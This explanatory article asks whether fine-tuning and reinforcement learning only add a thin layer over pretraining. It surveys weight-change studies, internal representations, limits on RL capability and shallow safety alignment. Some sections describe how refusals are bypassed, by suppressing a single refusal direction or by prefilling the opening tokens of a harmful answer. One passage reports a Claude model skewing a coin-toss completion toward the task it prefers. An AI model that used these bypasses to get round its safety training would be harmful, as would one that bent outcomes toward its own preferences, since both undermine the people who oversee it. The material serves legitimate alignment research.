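# Training AI in stages: do fine-tuning and reinforcement learning only add layers over what pretraining taught?

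## What is the claim that AI training works in layers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Companies train these models in stages. A model first learns to predict an enormous body of text, and later stages turn it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and carries out tasks. One argument is that the later stages add only a thin layer of behaviour over tendencies that remain underneath, much as evolution, on a popular account, built newer brain functions over older ones. If so, an assistant's trained behaviour might break down under pressure, and its goals might conflict with one another.

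"Layer" is a metaphor here. Neural networks also have literal layers, the successive steps of computation that each input passes through, but the stages of training do not correspond to them. Each stage normally adjusts all the network's layers at once.

### One pipeline, stage by stage

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are the adjustable numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns the tokens so far into a probability for every possible next token. Training starts from random weights. The model processes a stretch of real text, and at each position the training program computes a penalty, the loss, which is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. For a text of *T* tokens the usual loss is

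$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for all the weights together. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 0.69; one to which it gave a probability of 1% costs 4.6. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Each training step uses it to move the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

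Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) documented a complete small pipeline of this kind in *Alignment Pretraining*, for models with 6.9 billion weights. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens of general web text. Pretraining yields a base model, which can continue almost any document but has no settled role in a conversation. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that a base model may follow a question with another question, since questions often come in runs in its training text. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) similarly describes the base model of a far larger system as having broad knowledge and predictive skill, but nothing yet specified about how it should behave.

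Midtraining came next, on 50 billion tokens, with the same loss function as pretraining but different data. Tice and colleagues used 25 billion tokens of long documents, 24 billion of higher-quality text and 1 billion of multiple-choice questions, and they lengthened the text the model can process at once from 2,048 tokens to 16,384. Other developers already include assistant-like material at this stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the model for later training, so the stages don't cleanly separate learning about text from learning to be an assistant.

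Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example conversations where an assistant answers well. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and trained on the full set twice, for a total of about 4 billion tokens. The objective is still next-token prediction, so in their pipeline this stage differs mathematically from pretraining only in the choice of text.

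Preference training changes the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. Tice and colleagues used this method with 270,000 pairs, about 26,000 of them on safety. The safety examples in both stages make up safety training, the part of post-training that aims to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well.

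Their pipeline ends there, but most leading developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a detailed recipe. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, a grader scores them, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely. In the simplest version, if 4 of the 16 succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so Xiaomi discards such groups. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains that the earlier stages, pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, fit a fixed body of text, while reinforcement learning works on the model's own output. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on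 the earlier stages, because it can strengthen a solution only if the model already produces one now and then.

### How small are the later stages?

The later stages of training use a very small share of the tokens. In Tice and colleagues' pipeline, the 4 billion fine-tuning tokens are 0.7% of the total, not counting the preference pairs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects figures for two open models, Hugging Face's SmolLM3 and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, and the proportions are much the same.

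| Model | Pretraining | Midtraining | Post-training | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues' 6.9B model | 500 billion | 50 billion | about 4 billion | 0.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion | 0.7% |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion | 0.3% |

Counting tokens makes the argument look stronger than it is, though, because a token of reinforcement learning takes more computation than a token of pretraining. The model has to write each attempt before it can learn from it, and something has to grade the result. Xiaomi attributes only 43.5% of its reinforcement learning cost to the training itself; the rest is for generating and grading attempts. For the larger version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base model and 9 on post-training, then ran reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors.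 That extension alone took roughly 4,700 processor-days, nearly 12% of the roughly 40,700 used for the main pretraining run.

The later stages of training are also growing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* dates the era of scaling up pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a shift since then towards large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of a pretrained model. Each step of Xiaomi's run processes 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, so a single step comes close to the whole of Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning. The 30 steps that Xiaomi charts total roughly 80 to 110 billion tokens, which is still only about a third of a percent of the 30 trillion in pretraining. Those steps lifted the larger model from 58.4 to 72.6 on a test of long software-engineering tasks, at a cost of $2.6 million. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*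 (2026) estimates that the best share of computing power to give reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million weights to about 28% for one with 680 million. Those are tiny models, and the pattern may not extend to large ones. Even so, it is increasingly doubtful that the later stages take little effort, though they do use few tokens compared with pretraining.

### The argument

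Set out in steps, the case for layering runs as follows.

1. The later stages of training are small next to pretraining.
2. They change a model's behaviour more than its underlying dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, whether or not those tendencies are now showing.
3. The old dispositions can return, for instance when a user finds the right prompt or someone trains the model further.
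4. New generations of models may start from the weights of older ones, and so may carry old dispositions forward.
5. A trained AI therefore resembles a product of accretion, something built by adding new parts over old ones that remain, and it may be as internally divided as evolved minds supposedly are.

The small size of later training stages is weaker evidence than it looks that they leave a model's dispositions unchanged. How far a gradient step moves the weights doesn't depend on how many tokens came before it, and a small, well-chosen dataset can matter a great deal. Tice and colleagues sharply shifted their base models' behaviour by adding half a billion tokens during midtraining. The small size of these stages makes it plausible that they change a model only shallowly, but only experiments on the models can establish it.

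There is some direct evidence that fine-tuned models can still behave like their base models. Šekrst found that small fine-tuned models go most of the way back to base-model behaviour, at least in how they describe themselves, when the prompt lacks the hidden markers that normally show whose turn it is to speak. Large models do something similar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without those markers, and the model carried on as though the words were part of a programmer's notebook file. These results are easy to over-read, because post-training works almost entirely on marked-up conversations, and a model that behaves like its base model elsewhere may just be doing what nobody trained it to stop doing. The stronger claim is that even dispositions that training did target come back. Tice and colleagues support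 it by citing earlier work by Ji and colleagues on elasticity, the proposed tendency of a fine-tuned model to move back toward its pretraining distribution when it is trained further.

Outsiders can't easily tell how often new models start from old weights. SemiAnalysis' *rl environments and rl for science* asserts that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o, but that claim comes from an outside analyst rather than OpenAI. Even if it is right, models that all start from the same base have only one pretraining run beneath them, which is a weaker kind of inheritance than a chain in which each model starts from the last. Not every new model starts from old weights, since Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch.

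The final step of the argument is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection cannot redesign an animal from scratch, because every intermediate form has to survive and reproduce, so it modifies and adds to what already exists. On a popular account of the human brain, old systems for hunger and fear run alongside newer ones for planning, and they conflict when a person on a diet walks past a bakery. Neuroscientists dispute that account, and reusing old parts does not have to produce conflict. Marks and colleagues expect later training to reuse what pretraining built, much as evolution adapted the forelimb bones of an ancestral vertebrate to several purposes. A bat's wing contains those bones and works well as a wing. The argument therefore requires old and new parts to push towards different ends, in addition to the old parts surviving.

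### The monster behind the mask

Many people first met the idea as a cartoon. Know Your Meme's *shoggoth with smiley face artificial intelligence* traces the earliest known version to 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, when the Twitter user @TetraspaceWest posted a drawing of two monsters. *Meme in AI*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, describes one monster labelled GPT-3, the name of an OpenAI language model, and another labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", which has a small smiley-face mask. The monsters are shoggoths, from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, written in 1931. In the story, shoggoths are shapeless masses covered in temporary eyes. They were bred as servants but developed minds of their own and rebelled.

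Lambert's *What's With the Shoggoths?* traces the picture's history from there. Part of the thinking behind it dates from September 2022, when the pseudonymous writer Janus argued in the essay *Simulators* that a base model simulates the text it learned from and that none of the characters in its output is the model's own identity. In January 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander combined the picture with Janus's idea, describing RLHF as a process that leaves the simulator playing a single helpful character. The most widely shared drawing, by the user anthrupad, appeared on 5 February 2023 and turned the joke into a diagram of training, with the creature as pretraining, a small human face as supervised fine-tuning and a smiley on a stick as RLHF. That spring, Lambert records, Elon Musk tweeted a version that drew roughly 72,000 likes before he deleted it, and Helen Toner used the picture to explain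 training to a policy audience. In May Kevin Roose wrote about it in the *New York Times*. In his opening, reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?* (2023), an AI executive calls it "the most important meme in A.I."

The cartoon gets the proportions of the token counts roughly right, but it also portrays the shoggoth as an agent that wears the mask for its own reasons and could take it off. The layering argument doesn't need that claim, because old dispositions could persist in a model's weights without any hidden agent behind them. As early as March 2023, a LessWrong user, Robert_AIZI, asked whether anyone had evidence of a real identity under the masks, or whether there might be only a pile of masks. The writer Gwern replied that masks do not compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting. Gwern is right that some machinery must produce the behavior, but that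 leaves open whether the machinery has goals of its own.

### Two rival accounts

Marks and colleagues defend the view that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, the assistant's traits also come largely from pretraining, so they need not be a layer over something alien.

The other rival view starts from joint optimisation, the adjustment of all of a network's weights together to reduce one loss. Because later training changes the same weights that hold the earlier learning, it may merge old and new into one system, leaving no separate older part to resurface. One observation by Marks and colleagues fits this view. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a user's message about a coin toss that will decide Claude's next task, it favours the result that leads to the task it prefers, whereas its base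 model typically gives each side about even odds.

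## How much does later training change a pretrained model?

The most direct way to measure the effect of post-training is to compare a model before and after it. Researchers have compared the weights, the internal signals that the weights produce, and the problems the model can solve. Reinforcement learning changes the weights very little, while supervised fine-tuning changes nearly all of them. In both cases, the amount of weight change doesn't measure how much the model has learned.

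### Changes to the weights

A language model's weights are stored in large grids of numbers called matrices, and each matrix turns one list of numbers into another. Fine-tuning adds a grid of changes to each matrix. Those changes can be small in two different senses, low-rank and sparse.

A low-rank change has few independent directions. Here is one for a 3-by-3 matrix, made by multiplying a column by a row:

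$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0 & -0.2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0&-0.2\\0.2&0&-0.4\\0.3&0&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Six numbers determine all nine entries of the change. It has rank 1, so it can only shift the output along the direction (1, 2, 3), by an amount that depends on the input. For the input (1, 0, 0), it shifts the output by (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), and for (2, 5, 1), it doesn't shift the output at all. In a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-1 change takes 8,192 numbers, while an unrestricted change takes 16.8 million. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a model using only low-rank changes. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA can match full training in reinforcement learning, even at rank 1. Very few numbers were therefore enough to hold what reinforcement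 learning added in those tests.

Reinforcement learning can make sparse changes to a model, leaving most weights exactly as they were. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model for over 8,000 steps, 86% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of weights unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were scattered through nearly every matrix, and the changes had almost full rank, so unrestricted reinforcement learning doesn't produce a low-rank change even where one would be enough. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training and updated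 only the weights that had changed the first time, they got almost the same model.

These percentages are partly a product of rounding. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) puts the smallest step that changes a stored weight at roughly 1/256 of the weight's size, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. The usual step size in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003, which is about 26 times too small to change that stored value. Training software typically keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small steps accumulate, so some stored values do eventually change.

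Zhu and colleagues measured the unchanged share again with a test suited to this format. Some of their results:

| Starting model | Later training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 53.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Reinforcement learning, long mixed run (ProRL) | 38.4% |
| Qwen3 8B base | Supervised, mathematics and code | 0.6% |
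| Qwen3 8B base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 79.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 91.7% |

When Zhu and colleagues raised the step size, most of the apparent sparsity in reinforcement learning disappeared, though the gap between it and fine-tuning remains. They note that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also saw the sparsity mostly disappear with 32-bit storage. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change a great many weights by amounts too small to register, rather than leave most of the network untouched.

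Rounding doesn't explain which weights visibly change, though. That depends partly on the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In the part of the network they tabulated, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

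The source of the training text also matters, perhaps more than the type of training. A model needs little adjustment to produce text to which it already assigns a high probability. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while preference training on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged.

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, looked for a pattern in the changes. They used singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a set of input directions (*V*), a stretch factor for each (Σ), and a matching set of output directions (*U*). After post-training, the stretch factors had all grown or shrunk by about the same proportion α, and both sets of directions had turned by about the same rotation *Q*:

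$$W_{\text{post}} \approx (UQ)\,(\alpha\Sigma)\,(VQ)^{T}$$

He and Cao tested the formula by altering models with 1.5 billion weights. An instruction-tuned model scored 85.1% on a set of school mathematics problems, and 85.6% after they replaced its stretch factors with the base model's, suitably rescaled. With stretch factors from a sibling model pretrained on different data, it scored zero. The score also fell to zero when they undid the rotation on only one side, and recovered to 84.5% when they copied the rotation over from the other side.

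The transplants show that a post-trained matrix still depends on the particular structure that pretraining gave it. They don't establish He and Cao's stronger conclusion, that pretraining limits what a model can do and post-training only brings out abilities within that limit. A rotation in a space of 1,000 dimensions has 499,500 free numbers, about half as many as the whole matrix, which leaves plenty of room for new learning. Some of the pattern may not be specific to post-training either, because almost any slight change to a matrix turns both sets of directions together where two stretch factors are nearly equal.

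All these measures share a weakness, which is that they predict behaviour poorly. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, and then tested its older skills. At equal performance on the new task, the reinforcement-trained models had kept far more of what they knew. The size, sparsity and rank of the changes did not consistently track the forgetting. A better predictor was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output probabilities have moved from the old model's. For an old distribution *p* and a new one *q* it is

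$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

If a model moves from even odds between two answers to 90–10, the divergence is 0.51. Divergence measured on the new task alone accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy network and 71% in the language models. Reinforcement learning keeps divergence low because the model trains on its own attempts, which are answers it already gave some probability. In the toy network, however, supervised training on the correct labels closest to what the model already tended to output caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

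This is decent evidence for one part of the layering argument, that reinforcement learning can leave earlier abilities largely in place. But the retained abilities were things like general knowledge and programming, which nobody was trying to remove. Keeping them is very different from keeping a disposition that conflicts with the new training.

### Changes to the internal representations

As a model reads, each network layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rewrite such a list as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

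$$a \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here *a* is the list of activations, *b* is a fixed offset, each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, and each *f* is the strength of that direction. Nearly all the strengths are zero. Training penalises poor reconstruction and using too many directions. Researchers call these directions features, and they often match recognisable concepts, such as a topic or a programming language.

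A dictionary learned from a base model can then be used to test whether post-training gave the model a new set of internal concepts. If it did, the old dictionary would describe the new activations badly. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (Usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, found that base-model dictionaries usually reconstructed the chat versions' activations well. The exception was an early small model in Google's Gemma family, whose weights had also changed unusually much in post-training. So post-training appears mostly to reuse the concepts learned in pretraining. However, the test can miss small changes. Its score averages over all kinds of ordinary text, so a handful of new features that matter only for a specific behavior, such as declining a request, would barely affect it.

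Later training can change how a model uses a concept it already has. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, where a reasoning model stops and revises its approach. They found a direction in a base model's activations that triggered backtracking when they added it to the reasoning model derived from that base, but not when they added it to the base model. Later training had connected an existing direction to a new behaviour, which looks more like modifying an existing part than adding a layer on top.

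The case that later training adds only a thin layer looks strongest for refusal. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in the activations largely controlled whether a model refused. They found this in 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion weights. Suppressing the direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) traced most of the effect of safety training to about 5% of the neurons, the individual units of the network, in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*.

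Even if a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations, that is weak evidence that safety training only adds a filter to an otherwise unchanged model. To refuse the right requests, the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and doing so draws on concepts spread through the network.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for the separate safety component that the filter picture implies. They found that the directions in weight space that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened useful behaviour generally, and that harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. They found no part of the weights that held safety and little else. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing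 the underlying representations as an unsettled hypothesis about particular models and interventions. That seems right. Refusal can be easy to switch off even when it is thoroughly mixed in with everything else. These measurements can't show whether the behaviour beneath refusal survives intact, so that further training could recover it.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

The thin-layer idea, applied to abilities, is called the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight base model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning. Human judges rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. The experiment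 showed that a model can learn a good conversational manner from very little data. It couldn't show that more training would add nothing else, and it predates the large reinforcement learning runs that now produce reasoning models.

The argument has since moved to those runs, and it turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* are correct, the standard estimate is

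$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only A. A high score with one attempt (*k* = 1) therefore shows that a model solves problems reliably, while a high score at large *k* shows only that it can solve many of them at least occasionally.

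Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in almost all their tests, which covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. Trained models did better at *k* = 1, but their base models overtook them as *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at *k* = 128. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

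To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. For 24 of them, at least one derivation was sound. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked answers, did raise scores at every *k*. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as people then practised it, stays within what the base model can already do.

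A language model, however, gives every possible token some probability, so strictly speaking every proof is already within reach of every base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the fact that a few hundred attempts are practical to run. Qu (2026) adds in *Primitives and Paths* that no finite number of attempts can distinguish an impossible solution from a very unlikely one.

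On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability becomes less clear. A base model that gets each step of a 40-step task right half the time would complete the whole task about once in a trillion attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it would complete the task about two times in three. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but the model can now do something it could not do in practice before.

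Several replies to Yue and colleagues find real gains from reinforcement learning under particular conditions. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained tiny models, with 100 million weights, entirely on artificial arithmetic problems of 2 to 10 steps, so they knew what the base model had already seen. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range. Training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42%, but training on much harder problems didn't help. When Zhang and colleagues put the same problems in an unfamiliar setting, reinforcement learning transferred to it only if the setting had made up about 1% of pretraining, and failed to transfer at 0.1%.

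When every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has no training signal. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, avoided this by giving the model a stronger teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then applying reinforcement learning, and repeating the cycle three times. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Reinforcement learning didn't achieve this alone, since the new material came from the teacher, but the model needed very little of that help.

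Researchers disagree more about whether reinforcement learning can invent a strategy. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both, and then trained them on longer puzzles. Those taught one method stalled at 50% to 60%, while those taught both soon passed 95% because they learned which method suited which puzzle, but no new method appeared. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on one kind of geometry problem by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but left it near zero in most settings that called for an unfamiliar approach.

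On the other side, Qu describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned two functions separately. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the result of the other, though it had never seen an example of this. Qu's own experiments on three small models suggest why results differ. Models that had mastered every component still learned nothing when none of their attempts contained a complete solution, but a modest number of worked examples combining the components was enough to get learning started.

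The evidence that reinforcement learning expands what agents can do, acting through tools over many steps, is weaker than claimed. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used it to train a model to answer questions that require one search to build on another. Given 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100, while the starting model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model missed and missed one that the starting model solved. Two equally able models would split at least that unevenly about a fifth of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions lowered the total to 73, so the difference between the two methods is more convincing than the gain from reinforcement learning. The starting model had already been post-trained, so the study doesn't compare reinforcement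 learning with a true base model.

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, most directly challenges the limit that Yue and colleagues found. Liu's team trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for far longer than usual on a wide mix of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems on which the starting model failed in every attempt, and that it improved most where the starting model had been weakest. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that continued scaling might overcome this limit. Together, these studies make a fixed limit unlikely. Reinforcement learning builds on what a model can occasionally do, and each improvement brings new problems within reach. It depends heavily on pretraining at the start, but less clearly so after long training.

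### The growth of post-training

The length of those runs has changed quickly. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that pretraining used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made it worthwhile to use far more compute in post-training. Epoch AI thinks this is how OpenAI built GPT-5 with less total training compute than its predecessor, and cites an estimate that developers could scale up post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to matching it in eight months, so the pace could not last long.

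Openly documented runs fall somewhere in between. Olmo 3's extended reinforcement learning used nearly 12% as much processor time as its main pretraining run, already far above the old ratio of one to a hundred. Leading companies rarely publish the split for their own models.

Using more compute doesn't guarantee changing more weights, since much of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts. In one run that Mukherjee and colleagues followed, the share of unchanged weights fell at first and then levelled off near 80%. But when Zhu and colleagues compared runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model, the two long ProRL runs changed the most weights. Checking whether the pattern holds for today's largest runs requires the weights from before and after, and for closed models only the companies have them.

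## Why does safety training mostly change the first few words?

Safety training mostly changes the opening words of a model's replies. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this pattern shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. A shallowly aligned model turns down a harmful request because it has learned to open its reply with a refusal. Further into the reply, it predicts each next token much as its base model would.

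A formal definition comes from Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Let *x* be the request and *y*≤*t* the first *t* tokens of a reply. For a small tolerance ε, alignment is shallow if there is some position *t*\* after which

$$\lVert p_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) - p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{\le t}) \rVert < \varepsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t^*$$

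Each *p* is a full list of next-token probabilities, and the double bars denote the distance between the two lists. The definition also requires the aligned model to match its safety training data over the first few tokens, so it opens with refusals.

A model can meet this definition and still look perfectly safe in ordinary use. Qi and colleagues give an extreme case in which safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves every later token certain once the earlier ones are in place. The probability of the whole answer is then 0 × 1 × 1 × …, which is zero, but if the first token does appear, the rest of the answer follows.

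### Measuring the change position by position

To find out where real models differ, Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful instructions from a safety benchmark and got a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safety training undone. They fed these answers, one token at a time, to an aligned model and its base model, and compared the two models' predictions at each position. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also predicted forgetting in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, with the aligned model's probabilities as *p* and the base model's as *q*.

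Suppose the aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 96% and the base model gives it 2%. If we count all other tokens as one, the divergence is 3.59. If the aligned model gives a later token 97% and the base model gives it 95%, the divergence is only 0.005.

Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of aligned models with those of models with no safety training, using the text of harmful answers. In both model families they tested, Llama 2 and Gemma, the predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than afterwards. By the later positions, the aligned model was continuing a reply that was already harmful, and its predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

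Qi and colleagues also tested the reverse, starting a base model's reply with the opening words of a refusal. Without that opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. With "I apologize" alone, both were about 14%. The aligned versions of these models began with one or two stock phrases about 96% of the time, so safety training could have achieved most of its measured effect just by making those phrases likely.

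This is good evidence that safety training can take a shortcut, but it fits poorly with the image of a monster behind a mask. The base model continues a refusal as readily as a harmful answer, because both patterns are in its training text. The behavior underneath the refusal seems more like a strong tendency to finish whatever reply has begun than a fixed harmful disposition.

Aligned models still often continue a harmful answer that has been started for them. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama 2 model produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens supplied, it did so 57.0% of the time.

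### Why the later tokens change so little

Lyu and colleagues explain shallow alignment through what they call autoregressive consistency, a base model's tendency to continue a text in keeping with what came before. The model may give the first word of a refusal a low probability, since questions in ordinary text usually get answers. But once a response begins with "I cannot", the base model can already predict the rest fairly well, so training has little left to correct.

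The loss function makes this precise. A model gives every token a score *z* and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The loss at one position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. Its slope with respect to the correct token's score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If the first refusal token has a probability of 0.02, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is −0.98, so training raises that score strongly. If a later token already has a probability of 0.95, the slope is −0.05, about a twentieth as large. The update therefore mostly changes the opening. The later predictions stay close to the base model's and remain easy, so the next training step mostly changes the opening too.

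Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals never includes the later part of a harmful answer, and the model's confidence in those later tokens also helps keep its predictions from changing. If a token has probability *p*, a small change to its score changes that probability by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. That factor is 0.25 when *p* is one half, but less than 0.05 when *p* is 0.95. So even when training alters weights that the model also uses to continue a harmful answer, the probability of a confidently predicted token hardly changes.

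Lyu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a theorem. They assume that, after some position, the base model gives each actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. They then prove that the later tokens' contribution to the gradient shrinks in proportion to the square root of ε, even over repeated steps of supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimisation. The proof also assumes that the steps are small enough to limit how far training moves the weights in total, so the trained model stays close to the base model partly because of that assumption.

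The theorem is also an idealisation in a more important way. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions, and found that the probabilities rose sharply after the opening but levelled off nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5 the slope is −0.5, which is roughly half the size of the slope at the first token rather than a twentieth. With ε at 0.5, the theorem's central bound also becomes trivial, because it only limits a quantity to less than 1, which is true of any set of probabilities.

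Lyu and colleagues reply, reasonably, that a probability of 0.5 is high for open-ended prose, where many wordings would do equally well. If the other half of the probability goes mostly to different ways of finishing the same refusal, the later tokens still produce a sizeable gradient, but it changes the model's phrasing more than its safety. The mechanism is therefore probably broadly right, though the proof covers only much more predictable text.

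Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs a different explanation, because the model trains on its own replies. Qi and colleagues point out that a model which nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one. Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that the training signal concentrates on the positions that decide whether a reply is harmful and vanishes after them, because later tokens can't change the score.

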